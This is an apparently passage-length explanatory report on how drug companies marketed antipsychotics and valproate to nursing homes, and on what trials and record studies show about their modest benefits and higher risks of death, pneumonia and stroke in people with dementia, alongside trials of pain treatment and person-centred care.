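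The internal summary of July 2003 had said that the drug's "track record in this area is not great." Three months later, Abbott Laboratories' sales plan, *Depakote Long Term Care 2004 Strategic Investment Proposal* (2003), put the year's revenue from Depakote in long-term care at $129 million. The planners wrote that the company had stopped its two main trials "for reasons unrelated to efficacy." This was true of the decisions to stop, but they left out that results were better on placebo. They also listed promoting the drug for agitation as a risk to the company. To address that risk, they proposed promoting it for epilepsy and bipolar disorder while also working to "disseminate" information about agitation.

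Like Johnson & Johnson, Abbott paid the pharmacies. It admitted paying millions of dollars in rebates tied to increases in Depakote use, and training consultant pharmacists to recommend the drug for agitation. In 2004 it gave one pharmacy company $16,250 to send letters favoring Depakote to 5,000 doctors who prescribed antipsychotics or Valium-type sedatives to nursing home residents. Abbott did not plead guilty to paying kickbacks, and those allegations remained part of the civil claims.

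Abbott agreed to pay $1.5 billion, including $700 million in the criminal case, according to the Department of Justice's *Abbott Labs to Pay $1.5 Billion To Resolve Criminal & Civil Investigations* (2012). The company said it was pleased to resolve the matter, Fox News reported. Its general counsel told Drug Discovery News that Abbott took its responsibility to patients seriously and had robust programs to keep its marketing within the law.

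### How much of the prescribing the campaigns explain

Nursing homes were already sedating residents before these campaigns began. Antipsychotic use in Tennessee nursing homes around 1990, before risperidone or olanzapine went on sale, was about as high as national use in 2011, after more than a decade of marketing for the newer drugs.

But the 1987 law had pushed use down in between, and marketing may well have helped to bring it back up. The timing fits only loosely, because use began to rise after 1995 and Lilly did not create its nursing home sales force until 1999. Risperidone had been on the market since 1994, though, and nursing home doctors had probably encountered marketing before the conduct in the federal cases.

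A company can sell more of a sedating drug without more residents being sedated. ConsumerAffairs' *Johnson & Johnson Pushed Drugs on Seniors, Suit Alleges* (2010) describes a lawsuit alleging that the Omnicare program aimed to "shift market share" to Johnson & Johnson. Abbott sent its letters to doctors who were already prescribing other sedating drugs. If a doctor switched a resident from haloperidol to risperidone, Johnson & Johnson gained a customer, but the resident was on an antipsychotic either way.

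CBS News' *J&J Nursing Home Kickback Scheme Tripled Sales, DOJ Alleges* reports the government's claim that Omnicare's yearly purchases from Johnson & Johnson rose from about $100 million to over $280 million. Those purchases included antibiotics and painkillers as well as Risperdal. In the Lilly case, prosecutors estimated how much Zyprexa the company had sold through illegal promotion because they needed a figure to set the fine. They did not have to work out what the same residents would have taken without the promotion.

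The sales pitches are evidence that homes had their own reasons to want sedation, since companies with a lot of money at stake presumably knew what their customers wanted. A promise of less nursing time appeals most to a home that is short of nurses, and the offer to escape the 1987 rules would have attracted nobody if homes had found the rules easy to follow.

Doctors were harder to persuade. In November 2000 a Lilly representative reported "getting a little grief" from some of them about promoting Zyprexa for dementia, and Lilly trained its sales force to answer such objections. The campaigns probably increased prescribing most by persuading doctors. A tired nurse could ask for something to keep a resident quiet, but a doctor had to order it, and the companies gave doctors a published trial and a reassuring account of the risks. Without the campaigns, doctors could still have prescribed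 haloperidol, and homes would have been just as short of staff at night.

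## Drug trials that found small benefits and more deaths

Doctors had little evidence with which to check the companies' claims, because much of the research was never published in a journal. Clive Ballard, a British psychiatrist, and a colleague reviewed the trials of newer antipsychotics in Alzheimer's disease for Cochrane, an international group that compiles medical evidence. Only six of the 16 placebo-controlled trials they found had been published in full in peer-reviewed journals, according to *Antipsychotics for the Treatment of Behavioral and Psychological Symptoms of Dementia (BPSD)*. They concluded that risperidone and olanzapine may reduce aggression, but that strokes and movement problems outweighed this modest benefit. They advised doctors to reserve the drugs for patients in serious distress or danger.

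### CATIE-AD

The National Institute of Mental Health, a federal research agency, paid for a more independent test called CATIE-AD. The manufacturers donated the drugs but took no part in the design, analysis or interpretation. Many of the researchers, though, had received fees from these companies. Schneider, Tariot and colleagues published the main results in *Effectiveness of Atypical Antipsychotic Drugs in Patients with Alzheimer’s Disease* (2006).

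The researchers enrolled 421 people with Alzheimer's disease at 42 American sites. Their average age was 78, and nearly all lived at home or in assisted living. All had delusions, hallucinations, aggression or agitation severe enough that a study doctor thought an antipsychotic was justified. An automated telephone system randomly assigned each patient to olanzapine, quetiapine, risperidone or placebo. The capsules looked identical, so neither doctors nor families knew what each patient was taking. Doctors could adjust the dose, and after the first two weeks they could stop the capsules if the patient was not doing well enough.

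The main measure was how long patients stayed on their capsules, up to 36 weeks. Earlier trials had mostly compared average scores on behavior scales, and had kept patients on a drug for 6 to 12 weeks whether or not it helped. Schneider and colleagues chose this measure because the decision to stop a drug reflects both its benefits and its side effects, as the doctor, caregiver and patient see them.

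| | Olanzapine | Quetiapine | Risperidone | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median weeks until stopping for any reason | 8.1 | 5.3 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Stopped because it did not work | 39% | 53% | 44% | 70% |
| Stopped because of side effects or death | 24% | 16% | 18% | 5% |
| Still taking it and at least slightly better at 12 weeks | 32% | 26% | 29% | 21% |
| Sedation | 24% | 22% | 15% | 5% |
| Confusion or change in mental state | 18% | 6% | 11% | 5% |
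| Stiffness, tremor or similar signs | 12% | 2% | 12% | 1% |

Patients stayed on the drugs no longer than they stayed on placebo. Olanzapine and risperidone did better than placebo when researchers counted only patients who stopped for lack of effect, but side effects canceled the advantage. The differences in how many patients had improved at 12 weeks were small enough to be due to chance.

Scores on the Neuropsychiatric Inventory started at about 37 and fell by 14 to 17 points on the drugs and by 9 points on placebo, a difference of 5 to 8 points. But only 150 patients were still on their original capsules when caregivers made these ratings at 12 weeks, and their doctors had seen some reason to continue. The comparison is therefore no longer between the randomly assigned groups.

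Patients on placebo showed more than half the improvement seen in patients on the drugs. Agitation comes and goes, and families tend to seek treatment when it is at its worst, so many patients improve in the following weeks whatever they take. A nurse or doctor who starts a drug then sees the patient settle and credits the drug. This may explain much of the confidence that experienced staff had in antipsychotics.

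The drugs also caused sedation three to five times as often as placebo did. As in Abbott's valproate trial, sleepiness alone could have lowered the scores. A caregiver who noticed it might also have guessed that the patient was on a real drug and given more hopeful ratings. Both effects would make the drugs look more effective than they are. Akathisia, a restlessness that can be mistaken for agitation, was rare at these low doses. The researchers checked 192 patients on a drug for it and found at least moderate akathisia in 2.

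The results may not carry over fully to nursing homes, since only 17 percent of the patients needed the equivalent of nursing home care. The quetiapine dose was also only a quarter to a half of the dose in two earlier nursing home trials. Doctors may have stopped the first drug sooner because they knew the patient could try another in a second phase. Schneider and colleagues concluded only that the drugs had no large benefit, and accepted that a bigger trial might have found a difference.

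### Functioning and quality of life

If an antipsychotic quiets people by relieving their distress, their quality of life should improve too. CATIE-AD could test this because the researchers also measured functioning, cognition, care needs and quality of life at regular intervals, as *Treatment of Alzheimer’s disease in Brazil* describes.

*Clinical Symptom Responses to Atypical Antipsychotic Medications in Alzheimer's Disease* (Sultzer, Davis and colleagues, 2008) compared patients' symptoms at the last rating before they stopped their first treatment. Those on olanzapine or risperidone had improved more than those on placebo in overall symptoms and in hostility and suspiciousness, but patients on olanzapine had become more withdrawn and depressed. Among patients still taking their capsules at 12 weeks, none of the drugs detectably improved functioning, care needs or quality of life, and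 patients on olanzapine managed everyday tasks worse than those on placebo.

This analysis is some of the best evidence on whether calmer patients were better off. The drugs seem to have made some patients less angry and less suspicious, which is a real gain for someone who believes her daughter is poisoning her. But the analysis found no sign that patients' lives improved overall. It could easily have missed a modest improvement because few patients remained at 12 weeks. It also relied on caregivers to judge quality of life, though any bias in their ratings would probably favor the drugs.

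The drugs may also have harmed patients' thinking. Over 36 weeks, patients on risperidone or olanzapine declined more than those on placebo in their total score on 18 cognitive tests, according to *The Use of Antipsychotic Drugs for Treating Behavioral Symptoms in Alzheimer’s Disease*. The first CATIE-AD report had found no worsening on a short standard test of memory and orientation, but the later analysis found a greater decline on that test with olanzapine.

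Few other researchers have looked at quality of life. *The consequences of antipsychotic medication use for people living with dementia*, a 2026 systematic review, includes 25 studies that reported deaths and two that reported quality of life.

### The average effect on behavior

A later Cochrane review, *Antipsychotics for agitation and psychosis in people with Alzheimer's disease and vascular dementia* (Mühlbauer, Möhler and colleagues, 2021), pooled trials, which gives a more precise estimate of the drugs' effects on behavior. Seven trials with 1,971 participants had compared a newer antipsychotic with placebo for agitation. Because the trials used different scales, the reviewers divided each difference by the standard deviation, a measure of the spread of the scores. The drugs reduced agitation by 0.21 standard deviations and psychosis by 0.11.

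Total scores on the Neuropsychiatric Inventory had a standard deviation of about 18 points at the start of CATIE-AD, so an effect of 0.21 standard deviations is about 4 points out of 144. A randomly chosen treated patient would have a better agitation result than a randomly chosen placebo patient about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if the drug did nothing. The reviewers suggested that the drugs may seem more effective in daily practice because symptoms often improve by themselves, as they did in the placebo groups.

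Other summaries are more favorable to risperidone. The review of drugs for behavioral symptoms that reported the cognitive decline also gives an effect of 1.5 points at 2 milligrams a day on the 0-to-9 aggression part of another scale, the BEHAVE-AD. That is a noticeable change, though the dose was twice the CATIE-AD average. *A Narrative Review of Studies Comparing Efficacy and Safety of Citalopram* cites a 2018 analysis of 36 trials with 5,585 participants, which estimated that the odds of improvement on risperidone were 1.96 times the odds on placebo. If 40 in 100 patients improved on placebo, about 57 in 100 would improve on risperidone, and the other 43 would face the drug's risks without improving.

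The average gain and the number of patients who improve are easier to reconcile than they look, because an average gain of a few points could mean that everybody improves slightly or that a minority improve a lot while most don't benefit. Counting patients who improve helps reveal the second pattern, but the result depends on how improvement is defined. Most of the trials covered in *Comparative efficacy and safety of quetiapine versus other atypical antipsychotics* required a 30 percent fall in a behavior score.

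### The death warning of 2005

In 2003, the FDA warned that risperidone and similar drugs might cause strokes in old people with dementia. Its April 2005 advisory, *Deaths with Antipsychotics in Elderly Patients with Behavioral Disturbances*, reported on deaths in 17 placebo-controlled trials of four newer antipsychotics, with 5,106 patients. Patients on the drugs were 1.6 to 1.7 times as likely to die as those on placebo. Most of the deaths were from heart problems, such as heart failure and sudden death, or infections, mainly pneumonia.

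The individual trials were too small to show this reliably. In CATIE-AD, for example, 5 of 279 patients on a drug died and 3 of 142 on placebo, a slightly lower rate on the drug. But 15 of the FDA's 17 trials had more deaths on the drug. If the drugs had made no difference and each trial were a coin toss, a result that lopsided would occur about once in 850 tries. The affected drugs belonged to three chemical classes, so the FDA concluded that the whole group probably shared the risk and asked for a boxed warning on every drug in it.

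Janssen's *RISPERDAL (RISPERIDONE) TABLETS/ORAL SOLUTION*, the label for risperidone, reports that about 4.5 percent of patients on a drug died over a typical 10-week trial, compared with about 2.6 percent on placebo. That is about 19 extra deaths per 1,000 patients treated, or one for every 53.

The FDA published little of the data behind its warning. Schneider, Dagerman and Insel published their own analysis, *Risk of Death With Atypical Antipsychotic Drug Treatment for Dementia* (2005). They pooled 15 trials, nine of them unpublished, in which 118 of 3,353 patients on a drug died (3.5 percent), compared with 40 of 1,757 on placebo (2.3 percent). They estimated one extra death for every 100 people treated, as Pallimed's *Risk of death with atypical antipsychotics in dementia* (2005), a post on a palliative care blog, explains. The plausible range was from one in 53 to one in 1,000. The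 FDA's figures are at the high-risk end of that range, but because patients were randomly assigned to a drug or placebo, it is hard to attribute the extra deaths to anything except the drugs.

Schneider and his coauthors also compared the deaths with the benefits. Trials suggested that doctors had to treat 4 to 12 patients for one to improve who would not have improved on placebo, so 9 to 25 patients would benefit for each extra death, or only about 4 to 13 at the FDA's rate. Schneider thought the benefits could still outweigh the risk for some patients. "This is not a paper about, 'these drugs kill,'" he told reporters, according to HealthDay's *Alzheimer's Drugs Raise Death Risk*.

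A man who is terrified for most of his waking hours might reasonably accept a one in 53 chance of dying sooner in exchange for a fair chance of relief, but the same risk looks much worse for a woman whose calling out mainly annoys her neighbors. Neither is likely to be able to weigh the choice. The trials also lasted about 10 weeks, while a nursing home resident might take the drug for years.

### The older drugs and the problem of confounding

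After the 2005 warning, doctors could switch back to haloperidol, an older drug without the boxed warning, although the FDA had already said that the older drugs might carry a similar risk. Few large placebo-controlled trials of these drugs existed, so researchers studied health records instead. In June 2008 the FDA extended the warning to all antipsychotics, relying partly on two Canadian studies described in its *Information for Healthcare Professionals* (2008).

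One of the studies, from Ontario, matched 27,259 people with dementia who had started an antipsychotic with similar people who had not. Those who started a newer drug died at 1.31 times the rate of non-users in the community and 1.55 times the rate in long-term care, according to PsychiatryOnline. Users of the older drugs had a slightly higher death rate than users of the newer ones. The other study covered 37,241 older people in British Columbia who had received an antipsychotic for any reason. The death rate among those on older drugs was at least as high as among those on newer ones.

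Observational studies of antipsychotics suffer from confounding, which means that something else affects both who gets the drug and who dies. Doctors give antipsychotics more often to people who are already very ill, because delirium and distress are common near death. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 nursing home residents are near the end of life, and 30 percent of them die within six months, compared with 5 percent of the other 800. Doctors give an antipsychotic to 100 of the very ill residents and 100 of the rest, and the drug has no effect on survival. It still appears to double the risk of death, because 35 of the 200 residents on the drug die (about 18 percent), compared with 65 of the 800 who are not on it (8 percent).

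One result in the British Columbia study suggests that something like this happened. Cancer was among the causes of death that differed most between users of the older and newer drugs. An antipsychotic is unlikely to cause a fatal cancer within 180 days, but doctors often give haloperidol to dying cancer patients for nausea and delirium. The FDA decided that neither study could show that the older drugs were more dangerous than the newer ones. It concluded only that they shared the risk, which was likely given the records and the similarity of the drugs.

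In *Antipsychotics, Other Psychotropics, and the Risk of Death in Patients With Dementia*, Maust, Kim and colleagues (2015) later estimated the risk for individual drugs. They compared American veterans with dementia who had started a drug with similar veterans who had not, and followed them for 180 days. They estimated one extra death for every 26 people on haloperidol, 27 on risperidone, 40 on olanzapine and 50 on quetiapine. These risks are higher than those found in the trials. This may be partly because the follow-up was longer than the trials' 10 weeks and ordinary patients are frailer than trial volunteers, but confounding probably also contributes.

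Some researchers have found no extra deaths. *Carer coping and resident agitation as predictors of quality of life* reports that English care home residents on antipsychotics died at almost exactly the same rate as other residents, after adjustment for age, sex, severity of dementia and other factors. The margin of error ran from 25 percent lower to 33 percent higher. In the 2026 review, five studies found death rates 14 to 20 percent higher among users than among non-users, four found no clear difference, and a cohort study in Taiwan found a lower rate among users.

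Such studies could plausibly miss a real risk for two reasons. Doctors who know about the warning may avoid giving the drugs to their frailest patients, which biases the comparison in the drugs' favor. Also, if the danger is greatest soon after starting, residents already on the drug when a study begins have survived that period. The English study had this weakness because it recruited residents regardless of their existing treatment. Its result is a good reason not to assume that every long-term user runs the risk seen in the trials, but it doesn't refute the randomized evidence.

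### Stopping the drugs in British care homes

The DART-AD trial used random assignment to deal with confounding, and it studied the people the debate was mostly about. Ballard and his colleagues recruited 165 people with Alzheimer's disease in British care homes who had been on an antipsychotic, mostly risperidone or haloperidol, for at least three months. They assigned half to continue the drug and half to switch to a placebo for 12 months. *Antipsychotics in Alzheimer's disease* discusses this trial among others.

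Stopping the drug made little difference to behavior on average. After six months, residents who had continued scored about 2.4 points better on the Neuropsychiatric Inventory than those on placebo, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Overall cognition was similar in the two groups, but verbal fluency declined more in residents who stayed on the drug. Residents with severe symptoms at the start may have done better if they continued, but the groups were small.

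In *The dementia antipsychotic withdrawal trial (DART-AD)*, Ballard, Hanney and colleagues (2009) then reported how long the residents lived. They followed the 128 who had started the trial treatment, 64 in each group.

| Share still alive | Continued the drug | Switched to placebo |
|---|---|---|
| After 12 months | 70% | 77% |
| After 24 months | 46% | 71% |
| After 36 months | 30% | 59% |

Taken at face value, the figures at 24 months mean one extra death for every four people kept on an antipsychotic. That seems too large to accept as a precise estimate, because each group had only 64 people and a few more or fewer deaths would change it considerably. The gap in deaths at 12 months was modest and could have been chance. Most of the gap appeared later, when the researchers no longer controlled who took an antipsychotic. Some people in the placebo group may have gone back on one and some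 in the other group may have stopped, although such switching would normally shrink the difference between the groups.

The result still deserves unusual weight because the trial randomly selected which care home residents on long-term treatment would stop the drug. As in the Tennessee experiment of 1990, the homes could have withdrawn the drug from most residents with little change in behavior, and the residents would quite possibly have lived longer.

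### Pneumonia, strokes and fractures

Death is one of several harms associated with antipsychotics. Mok, Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Multiple adverse outcomes associated with antipsychotic use in people with dementia*, looked for eight of these harms in English medical records. Their data covered 173,910 people diagnosed with dementia between 1998 and 2018, of whom 35,339 started an antipsychotic. They matched each person who started one with up to 15 others who were diagnosed with dementia at about the same time and were not on an antipsychotic. They adjusted for differences including age, other illnesses and other drugs.

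They found higher risks for seven of the eight outcomes. The exception was a dangerous disturbance of heart rhythm, which was too rare to support a firm conclusion. The hazard ratio in the table is the rate of each outcome among people currently taking an antipsychotic divided by the rate among those not taking one.

| Outcome | Hazard ratio | Users affected within 180 days | Non-users affected within 180 days | Extra cases per 1,000 users |
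|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 2.19 | 6.7% | 2.9% | 38 |
| Acute kidney injury | 1.72 | 2.3% | 1.4% | 9 |
| Blood clots in veins or lungs | 1.62 | 0.8% | 0.5% | 3 |
| Stroke | 1.61 | 3.0% | 1.9% | 11 |
| Fracture | 1.43 | 3.3% | 2.8% | 6 |
| Heart attack | 1.28 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1 |
| Heart failure | 1.27 | 1.8% | 1.4% | 4 |

Mok and colleagues also state that one extra person would get pneumonia for every nine treated over the first 180 days, which seems to be a mistake. They recorded 1,695 cases per 10,000 person-years among users and 601 among non-users. That difference amounts to one extra case per nine person-years of follow-up, not per nine patients treated for 180 days. Their figures for the share of people affected within 180 days imply one extra case for every 26 patients, which is still a lot of harm for a drug with a small average benefit.

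Pneumonia is a believable side effect, because a drowsy person with stiff throat muscles may not swallow properly, and food or saliva can then get into the lungs. But the timing in the English records suggests that confounding could explain some of the cases. In the first week on the drug, users had pneumonia at ten times the rate of non-users. An old person with a chest infection often becomes confused and agitated before anybody notices a cough, so some doctors probably prescribed an antipsychotic for agitation that pneumonia had already caused.

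Undiagnosed pneumonia cannot easily explain the later figures, because few cases go unnoticed for a year. The ratio fell to 3.4 for the rest of the first month and to about 2 for the next five months, but it was still 1.7 in the second year among people who stayed on the drug.

The researchers also checked for hidden differences between the groups by comparing rates of appendicitis and gallbladder inflammation, which antipsychotics have no known way of causing. People taking the drugs at the time had no more of either, which suggests they were not simply in worse health overall. Those who had stopped long before had more, and Mok and colleagues could not explain why. The researchers had no record of why each doctor had prescribed the drug, so the comparison could not fully account for people who were agitated because they were ill.

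The evidence that antipsychotics cause fractures is weaker. In an earlier study that Mok and colleagues cite, older patients had more falls and fractures in the two weeks before they started an antipsychotic than afterward. A fall, or whatever led to it, may have prompted the prescription. Dennis, Shine and colleagues (2017), in *Risk of Adverse Outcomes for Older People with Dementia Prescribed Antipsychotic Medication*, tried to remove this kind of bias from Welsh records by comparing users with non-users both before and after treatment began. If users already had twice as many blood clots as non-users before treatment, for example, only an increase beyond that would be attributed to the drug. By this measure, the risk of clots nearly doubled in the year after people started. The method can't be used for deaths, since everyone who starts a drug has survived until then.

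In the English data, haloperidol carried higher risks of pneumonia and fracture than risperidone, while quetiapine carried lower risks of pneumonia and stroke. Quetiapine may still not be the better choice, because it had the least evidence of benefit in CATIE-AD, where doctors used low doses. Low doses could explain both the lower risks and the limited evidence of benefit, but Mok and colleagues did not have reliable information on doses.

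### Patients who relapse without the drug

The best evidence that antipsychotics help some people comes from a trial that selected patients who had already improved. Devanand, Mintzer and colleagues (2012) gave risperidone, at an average of about 1 milligram a day, to 180 people with Alzheimer's disease who had psychosis or agitation with aggression (*Relapse Risk after Discontinuation of Risperidone in Alzheimer's Disease*). After 16 weeks, 112 had responded, meaning their main symptoms had fallen by at least 30 percent and a clinician judged them much improved.

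The researchers then randomly assigned 110 of these people to stay on risperidone or switch to placebo without knowing it. Over the next 16 weeks, 60 percent of those on placebo relapsed, compared with 33 percent of those who stayed on the drug. Some of the patients who had stayed on risperidone then switched to placebo too. Over another 16 weeks, 48 percent of them relapsed, compared with 15 percent of those who remained on the drug, though this comparison involved only 40 people.

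Stopping the drug did harm some patients, because their severe symptoms came back. A family who had seen a frightened or violent father become calm on risperidone would have good reason to object if a nursing home took him off it just to meet a target.

The trial also shows how hard it is to recognize such patients. Two in five of those who switched to placebo stayed well, so they apparently no longer needed the drug, and some may never have needed it. A third of those who continued the drug relapsed anyway. Judging by these figures, 62 of every 100 people who start risperidone would respond, and continuing it would prevent a relapse in about 17 of them over the next four months. This roughly agrees with the earlier estimate that one patient benefits for every 4 to 12 treated.

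These results fit with DART-AD better than they seem to. Devanand and colleagues tested people who had recently and clearly improved on the drug, whereas Ballard and colleagues studied care home residents who had taken an antipsychotic for months or years, whether or not it had visibly helped. Many of these residents probably no longer needed it. *Comparative Efficacy, Safety, Tolerability, and Effectiveness of Antipsychotics* describes a smaller withdrawal trial from 2004 in which most patients' behavior also stayed stable after they stopped taking risperidone or olanzapine. The same review found that patients on risperidone were less likely to relapse than those on placebo.

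Patients with severe aggression, paranoid beliefs or frightening hallucinations seem to have the most to gain from antipsychotics. Sultzer and colleagues saw improvement mainly in hostility and suspicion, and in DART-AD any benefit from continuing treatment was limited to people with severe symptoms. A later analysis of the Devanand trial found that patients who had been hallucinating, especially those who heard voices, were the most likely to relapse when they stopped the drug. British guidance similarly reserves antipsychotics for people who may harm themselves or others, or whose agitation, delusions or hallucinations cause them severe distress, according to *Systematic review and meta‐analysis of antipsychotic discontinuation in dementia*.

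None of these trials supports giving an antipsychotic to a resident who paces, calls out or resists a bath but is neither dangerous nor in obvious, severe distress. Even among severely affected patients, nobody can reliably predict who will respond. If a doctor does prescribe one, it is safest to use a low dose, stop within weeks if nothing improves, and try a gradual withdrawal after a few months even if the patient has improved. This requires nursing home staff who can tell whether a quieter resident is also more comfortable, and who have time to watch for a relapse.

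## Two trials that treated the causes of agitation

Sedation also lowers agitation scores, so a more informative test is to treat a likely cause of residents' distress without sedating them and see whether agitation falls. Researchers in Norway tried this with painkillers, though some of these could also sedate. An English program, WHELD (Well-being and Health for People with Dementia), used staff training and more social contact. Clive Ballard, who ran the DART-AD withdrawal trial, worked on both trials.

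### Painkillers in Norwegian nursing homes

Husebo, Ballard and colleagues (2011), in *Efficacy of treating pain to reduce behavioural disturbances in residents of nursing homes*, recruited 352 residents of 18 homes. All had moderate to severe dementia and a score of at least 39 on the Cohen-Mansfield inventory. Residents did not have to be in pain to enroll, but 57 percent had clinically relevant pain on a scale based on how residents react when a nurse guides them through standard movements.

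The researchers randomized whole units of the homes, because a nurse who has learned to look for pain in one resident will look for it in the others too. For eight weeks, 175 residents in 33 units received daily painkillers and 177 residents in 27 units received their usual care. The treatment had four steps, and where residents started depended mainly on what they were already taking:

1. Paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States), up to 3 grams a day.
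2. Morphine by mouth, up to 20 milligrams a day.
3. A skin patch of buprenorphine, another opioid, up to 10 micrograms an hour. Residents who had trouble swallowing started here.
4. Pregabalin, a drug for nerve pain, up to 300 milligrams a day.

After eight weeks, agitation scores were 7 points better in the treated units than in the others, a difference Husebo and colleagues put at 17 percent. In three earlier trials using the same inventory, risperidone's advantage over placebo was 3, 13 and 18 percent. Pain also fell, by 1.3 points on a 10-point scale. The researchers then stopped the painkillers, and agitation got worse over the next four weeks, as expected if pain had been causing some of it.

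The weakest part of the trial is its blinding. Research assistants got the scores by interviewing each resident's main caregiver, and neither the assistants nor the caregivers were supposed to know which units were giving the painkillers. The nurses who gave the treatment took no part in the ratings. But the other units had no placebo, so a caregiver could have noticed a resident's new tablets or skin patch, and noticed when they stopped. The Mental Elf, a blog that reviews mental health research, advised caution for this reason. Husebo and colleagues accepted that full blinding is hard to achieve in a nursing home.

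A second objection is that opioids and pregabalin can make people sleepy, so the treatment might have quieted some residents just as an antipsychotic would. Husebo and colleagues replied that only 25.6 percent of treated residents got sedating drugs, although their own counts add up to 55 of 175, or 31 percent. The other 120 received paracetamol, which does not sedate. If paracetamol had done nothing, the 55 on sedating drugs would have had to improve by an average of about 22 points to produce the overall average gain of 7, and 22 points is roughly three times the best risperidone result. Treated residents also did no worse than the control group in cognition or everyday tasks. Sedation may explain part of the improvement but probably not most of it. Biased ratings are a bigger worry, because they could have affected the results for paracetamol too.

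### Later tests against placebo

A further analysis of the Norwegian trial suggested that the painkillers had also eased depression. Erdal, Flo and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Efficacy and Safety of Analgesic Treatment for Depression in People with Advanced Dementia*, comparing painkillers with identical-looking placebo tablets and patches. Their 162 patients, in 47 Norwegian nursing homes, had both dementia and depression. On a depression scale from 0 to 38, scores fell over 13 weeks by 3.3 points on placebo and 0.7 points on painkillers.

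The buprenorphine patch seems to have caused many of the problems. Of the 44 patients who received it, 23 left the trial because of side effects, worsening health or death, compared with 10 of the 82 on placebo. Paracetamol reduced pain between weeks 6 and 13 but did not improve depression.

This trial weakens confidence in the earlier ratings, because an apparent benefit did not recur when nobody knew who was on the real drug. It doesn't refute the earlier result on agitation, which it did not set out to test. It also counts against buprenorphine, which 39 of the treated residents in the first trial had received.

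*Long-Term Pain Treatment Did Not Improve Sleep in Nursing Home Patients* reports a similar placebo-controlled trial of the same two drugs. It found no overall benefit, though patients on buprenorphine slept over an hour longer than before. The researchers thought these patients had benefited, but a sedative would also have made them sleep longer.

Claud Regnard, a palliative care doctor, made a different criticism of the 2011 trial in a letter to the *BMJ*, which Bonifer summarizes in *Schmerztherapie bei Demenz*. He argued that doctors should look for other causes of distress before trying painkillers, which have risks such as constipation from opioids. His advice makes sense for opioids, particularly as constipation can make someone agitated, but it is less convincing for paracetamol. If a resident cannot say whether she is in pain, a few weeks on paracetamol are a fairly safe way to find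 out, as long as someone stops it if nothing changes.

### Drug reviews with and without social contact

The first WHELD trial, published in 2016, covered 277 residents of 16 homes for nine months. Staff in every home learned person-centered care, which means planning a resident's care around her history, interests and abilities. The researchers then randomly chose eight homes for each of three additions, with many homes getting more than one:

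- Antipsychotic review, in which doctors learned the prescribing guidelines and tried to stop the drugs in residents who had taken them for at least three months.
- Social interaction, in which staff spent up to an hour a week with each resident on activities that suited her.
- Exercise, also planned for each resident.

This is a factorial design, which lets researchers test treatments separately and in combination. In *Isn't Your Staff Trained To Manage My Mother?*, an editorial published with the trial, Steinberg (2016) reports that half of the residents on antipsychotics stopped taking them in the homes with reviews, while none did in the other homes.

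But residents whose homes had reviews without the social program scored 7.4 points worse on the Neuropsychiatric Inventory, a measure of symptoms, than residents of homes with neither, according to Ballard, Orrell and colleagues in *Improving mental health and reducing antipsychotic use in people with dementia in care homes*. Symptoms did not get worse in homes that combined reviews with the social program. The death rate was highest in homes with neither, at 35 percent of residents, compared with 28 percent in homes with reviews alone and 19 percent in homes with both. Only the combination reduced deaths by more than chance could easily explain.

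There was no good evidence that reviews alone helped the residents, and they may have done harm, though a regulator who counted prescriptions would have seen them as a success. English doctors had already cut back on antipsychotics by this time, so the people still taking them probably included more who needed them than in the Tennessee homes of 1990. Stopping the drug without offering anything else could easily leave a frightened resident worse off.

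Effects this large are hard to believe, though. Only 18 percent of residents were on an antipsychotic at the start, so if half of them stopped, that was about 9 in every 100 residents. Even if stopping had saved all their lives, deaths would have fallen by 9 percentage points, not 16. And for the average symptom score to get 7.4 points worse, each of them would have had to get about 80 points worse, on a scale that ends at 144. The reviews may have changed other parts of residents' care, but ordinary differences between a handful of homes probably explain much of both results. Social interaction without reviews was also followed by worse symptoms, which is hard to explain except by such differences.

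None of the additions reduced agitation, separately or together. Exercise improved overall symptoms by 3.6 points but had no clear effect on depression.

### The larger WHELD trial

Ballard, Corbett and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of person-centred care training and person-centred activities on quality of life*, tested a cheaper version in 69 homes with 847 residents. Two staff members in each home, called champions, trained for one day a month for four months and then taught their colleagues. Each therapist supported the champions in nine homes. The aim was again to give each resident an hour of activities a week. By comparison, residents in some homes have as little as two minutes of social interaction a day, according to NIHR Evidence, a British research summary service.

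The table shows average changes over nine months among the 553 residents who completed the trial. Most of the others had died.

| Measure | WHELD | Usual care | Advantage of WHELD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of life, from 31 to 124 (higher is better) | +4.8 | +2.2 | 2.5 |
| Agitation, Cohen-Mansfield inventory | −4.1 | +0.1 | 4.3 |
| All symptoms, Neuropsychiatric Inventory | −2.6 | +1.9 | 4.6 |

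These gains are small. The effect on agitation was 0.23 standard deviations, close to the 0.21 that the Cochrane reviewers found for the newer antipsychotics. But WHELD included residents who were not agitated at the start and had little room to improve. Antipsychotic use did not change in either group, so extra sedation from these drugs cannot explain why the WHELD residents were calmer. Their quality of life also improved, which CATIE-AD had not found for any of its three drugs.

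However, staff supplied the quality of life ratings. The interviewers did not know which homes had the program, and champions did not give ratings, but other staff knew whether their home had received training, and those in trained homes may have been more hopeful. A separate measure of how staff treated residents gives the quality of life result some support, since the share of positive interactions rose by about 20 percent more in the WHELD homes.

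It is less clear why the program worked. If agitation expresses unmet needs, the program should have reduced agitation by meeting those needs, yet Ballard and colleagues found no detectable change in pain, mood or a score for unmet needs. The needs score may not have measured the value of having someone to talk to. In an exploratory analysis, residents with severe dementia, who are the least able to tell anyone how they feel, showed no gain in quality of life, probably because most of the activities depended on conversation.

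The fall in deaths seen in the first trial did not recur. The paper reports that deaths were 1.08 times as common with WHELD as with usual care, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But its figures are inconsistent, presumably because one of the group labels is wrong. The ratio matches its count of 122 deaths with WHELD and 103 with usual care only if the WHELD group had 443 residents, and the paper elsewhere gives that group 404. If 404 is correct, about 30 percent died with WHELD and 23 percent with usual care, a difference that would be harder to attribute to chance.

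One of the two reasons Ballard and colleagues give for why antipsychotic use did not fall is that fewer than 10 percent of residents were taking the drugs at the start. This figure seems to be a mistake, because the paper divides the number of users in each group by the number of residents in both groups combined. McDermid, Ballard and colleagues (2023) confirm in *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on neuropsychiatric symptoms and antipsychotic prescribing* that the true figure was about 18 percent. The first trial had started from the same level, and reviews had halved antipsychotic use.

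Their other reason is much more persuasive. In the first trial the researchers trained the doctors. In the second they sent the doctors educational materials and relied on care staff to ask for a review, although only a prescriber can stop the drug.

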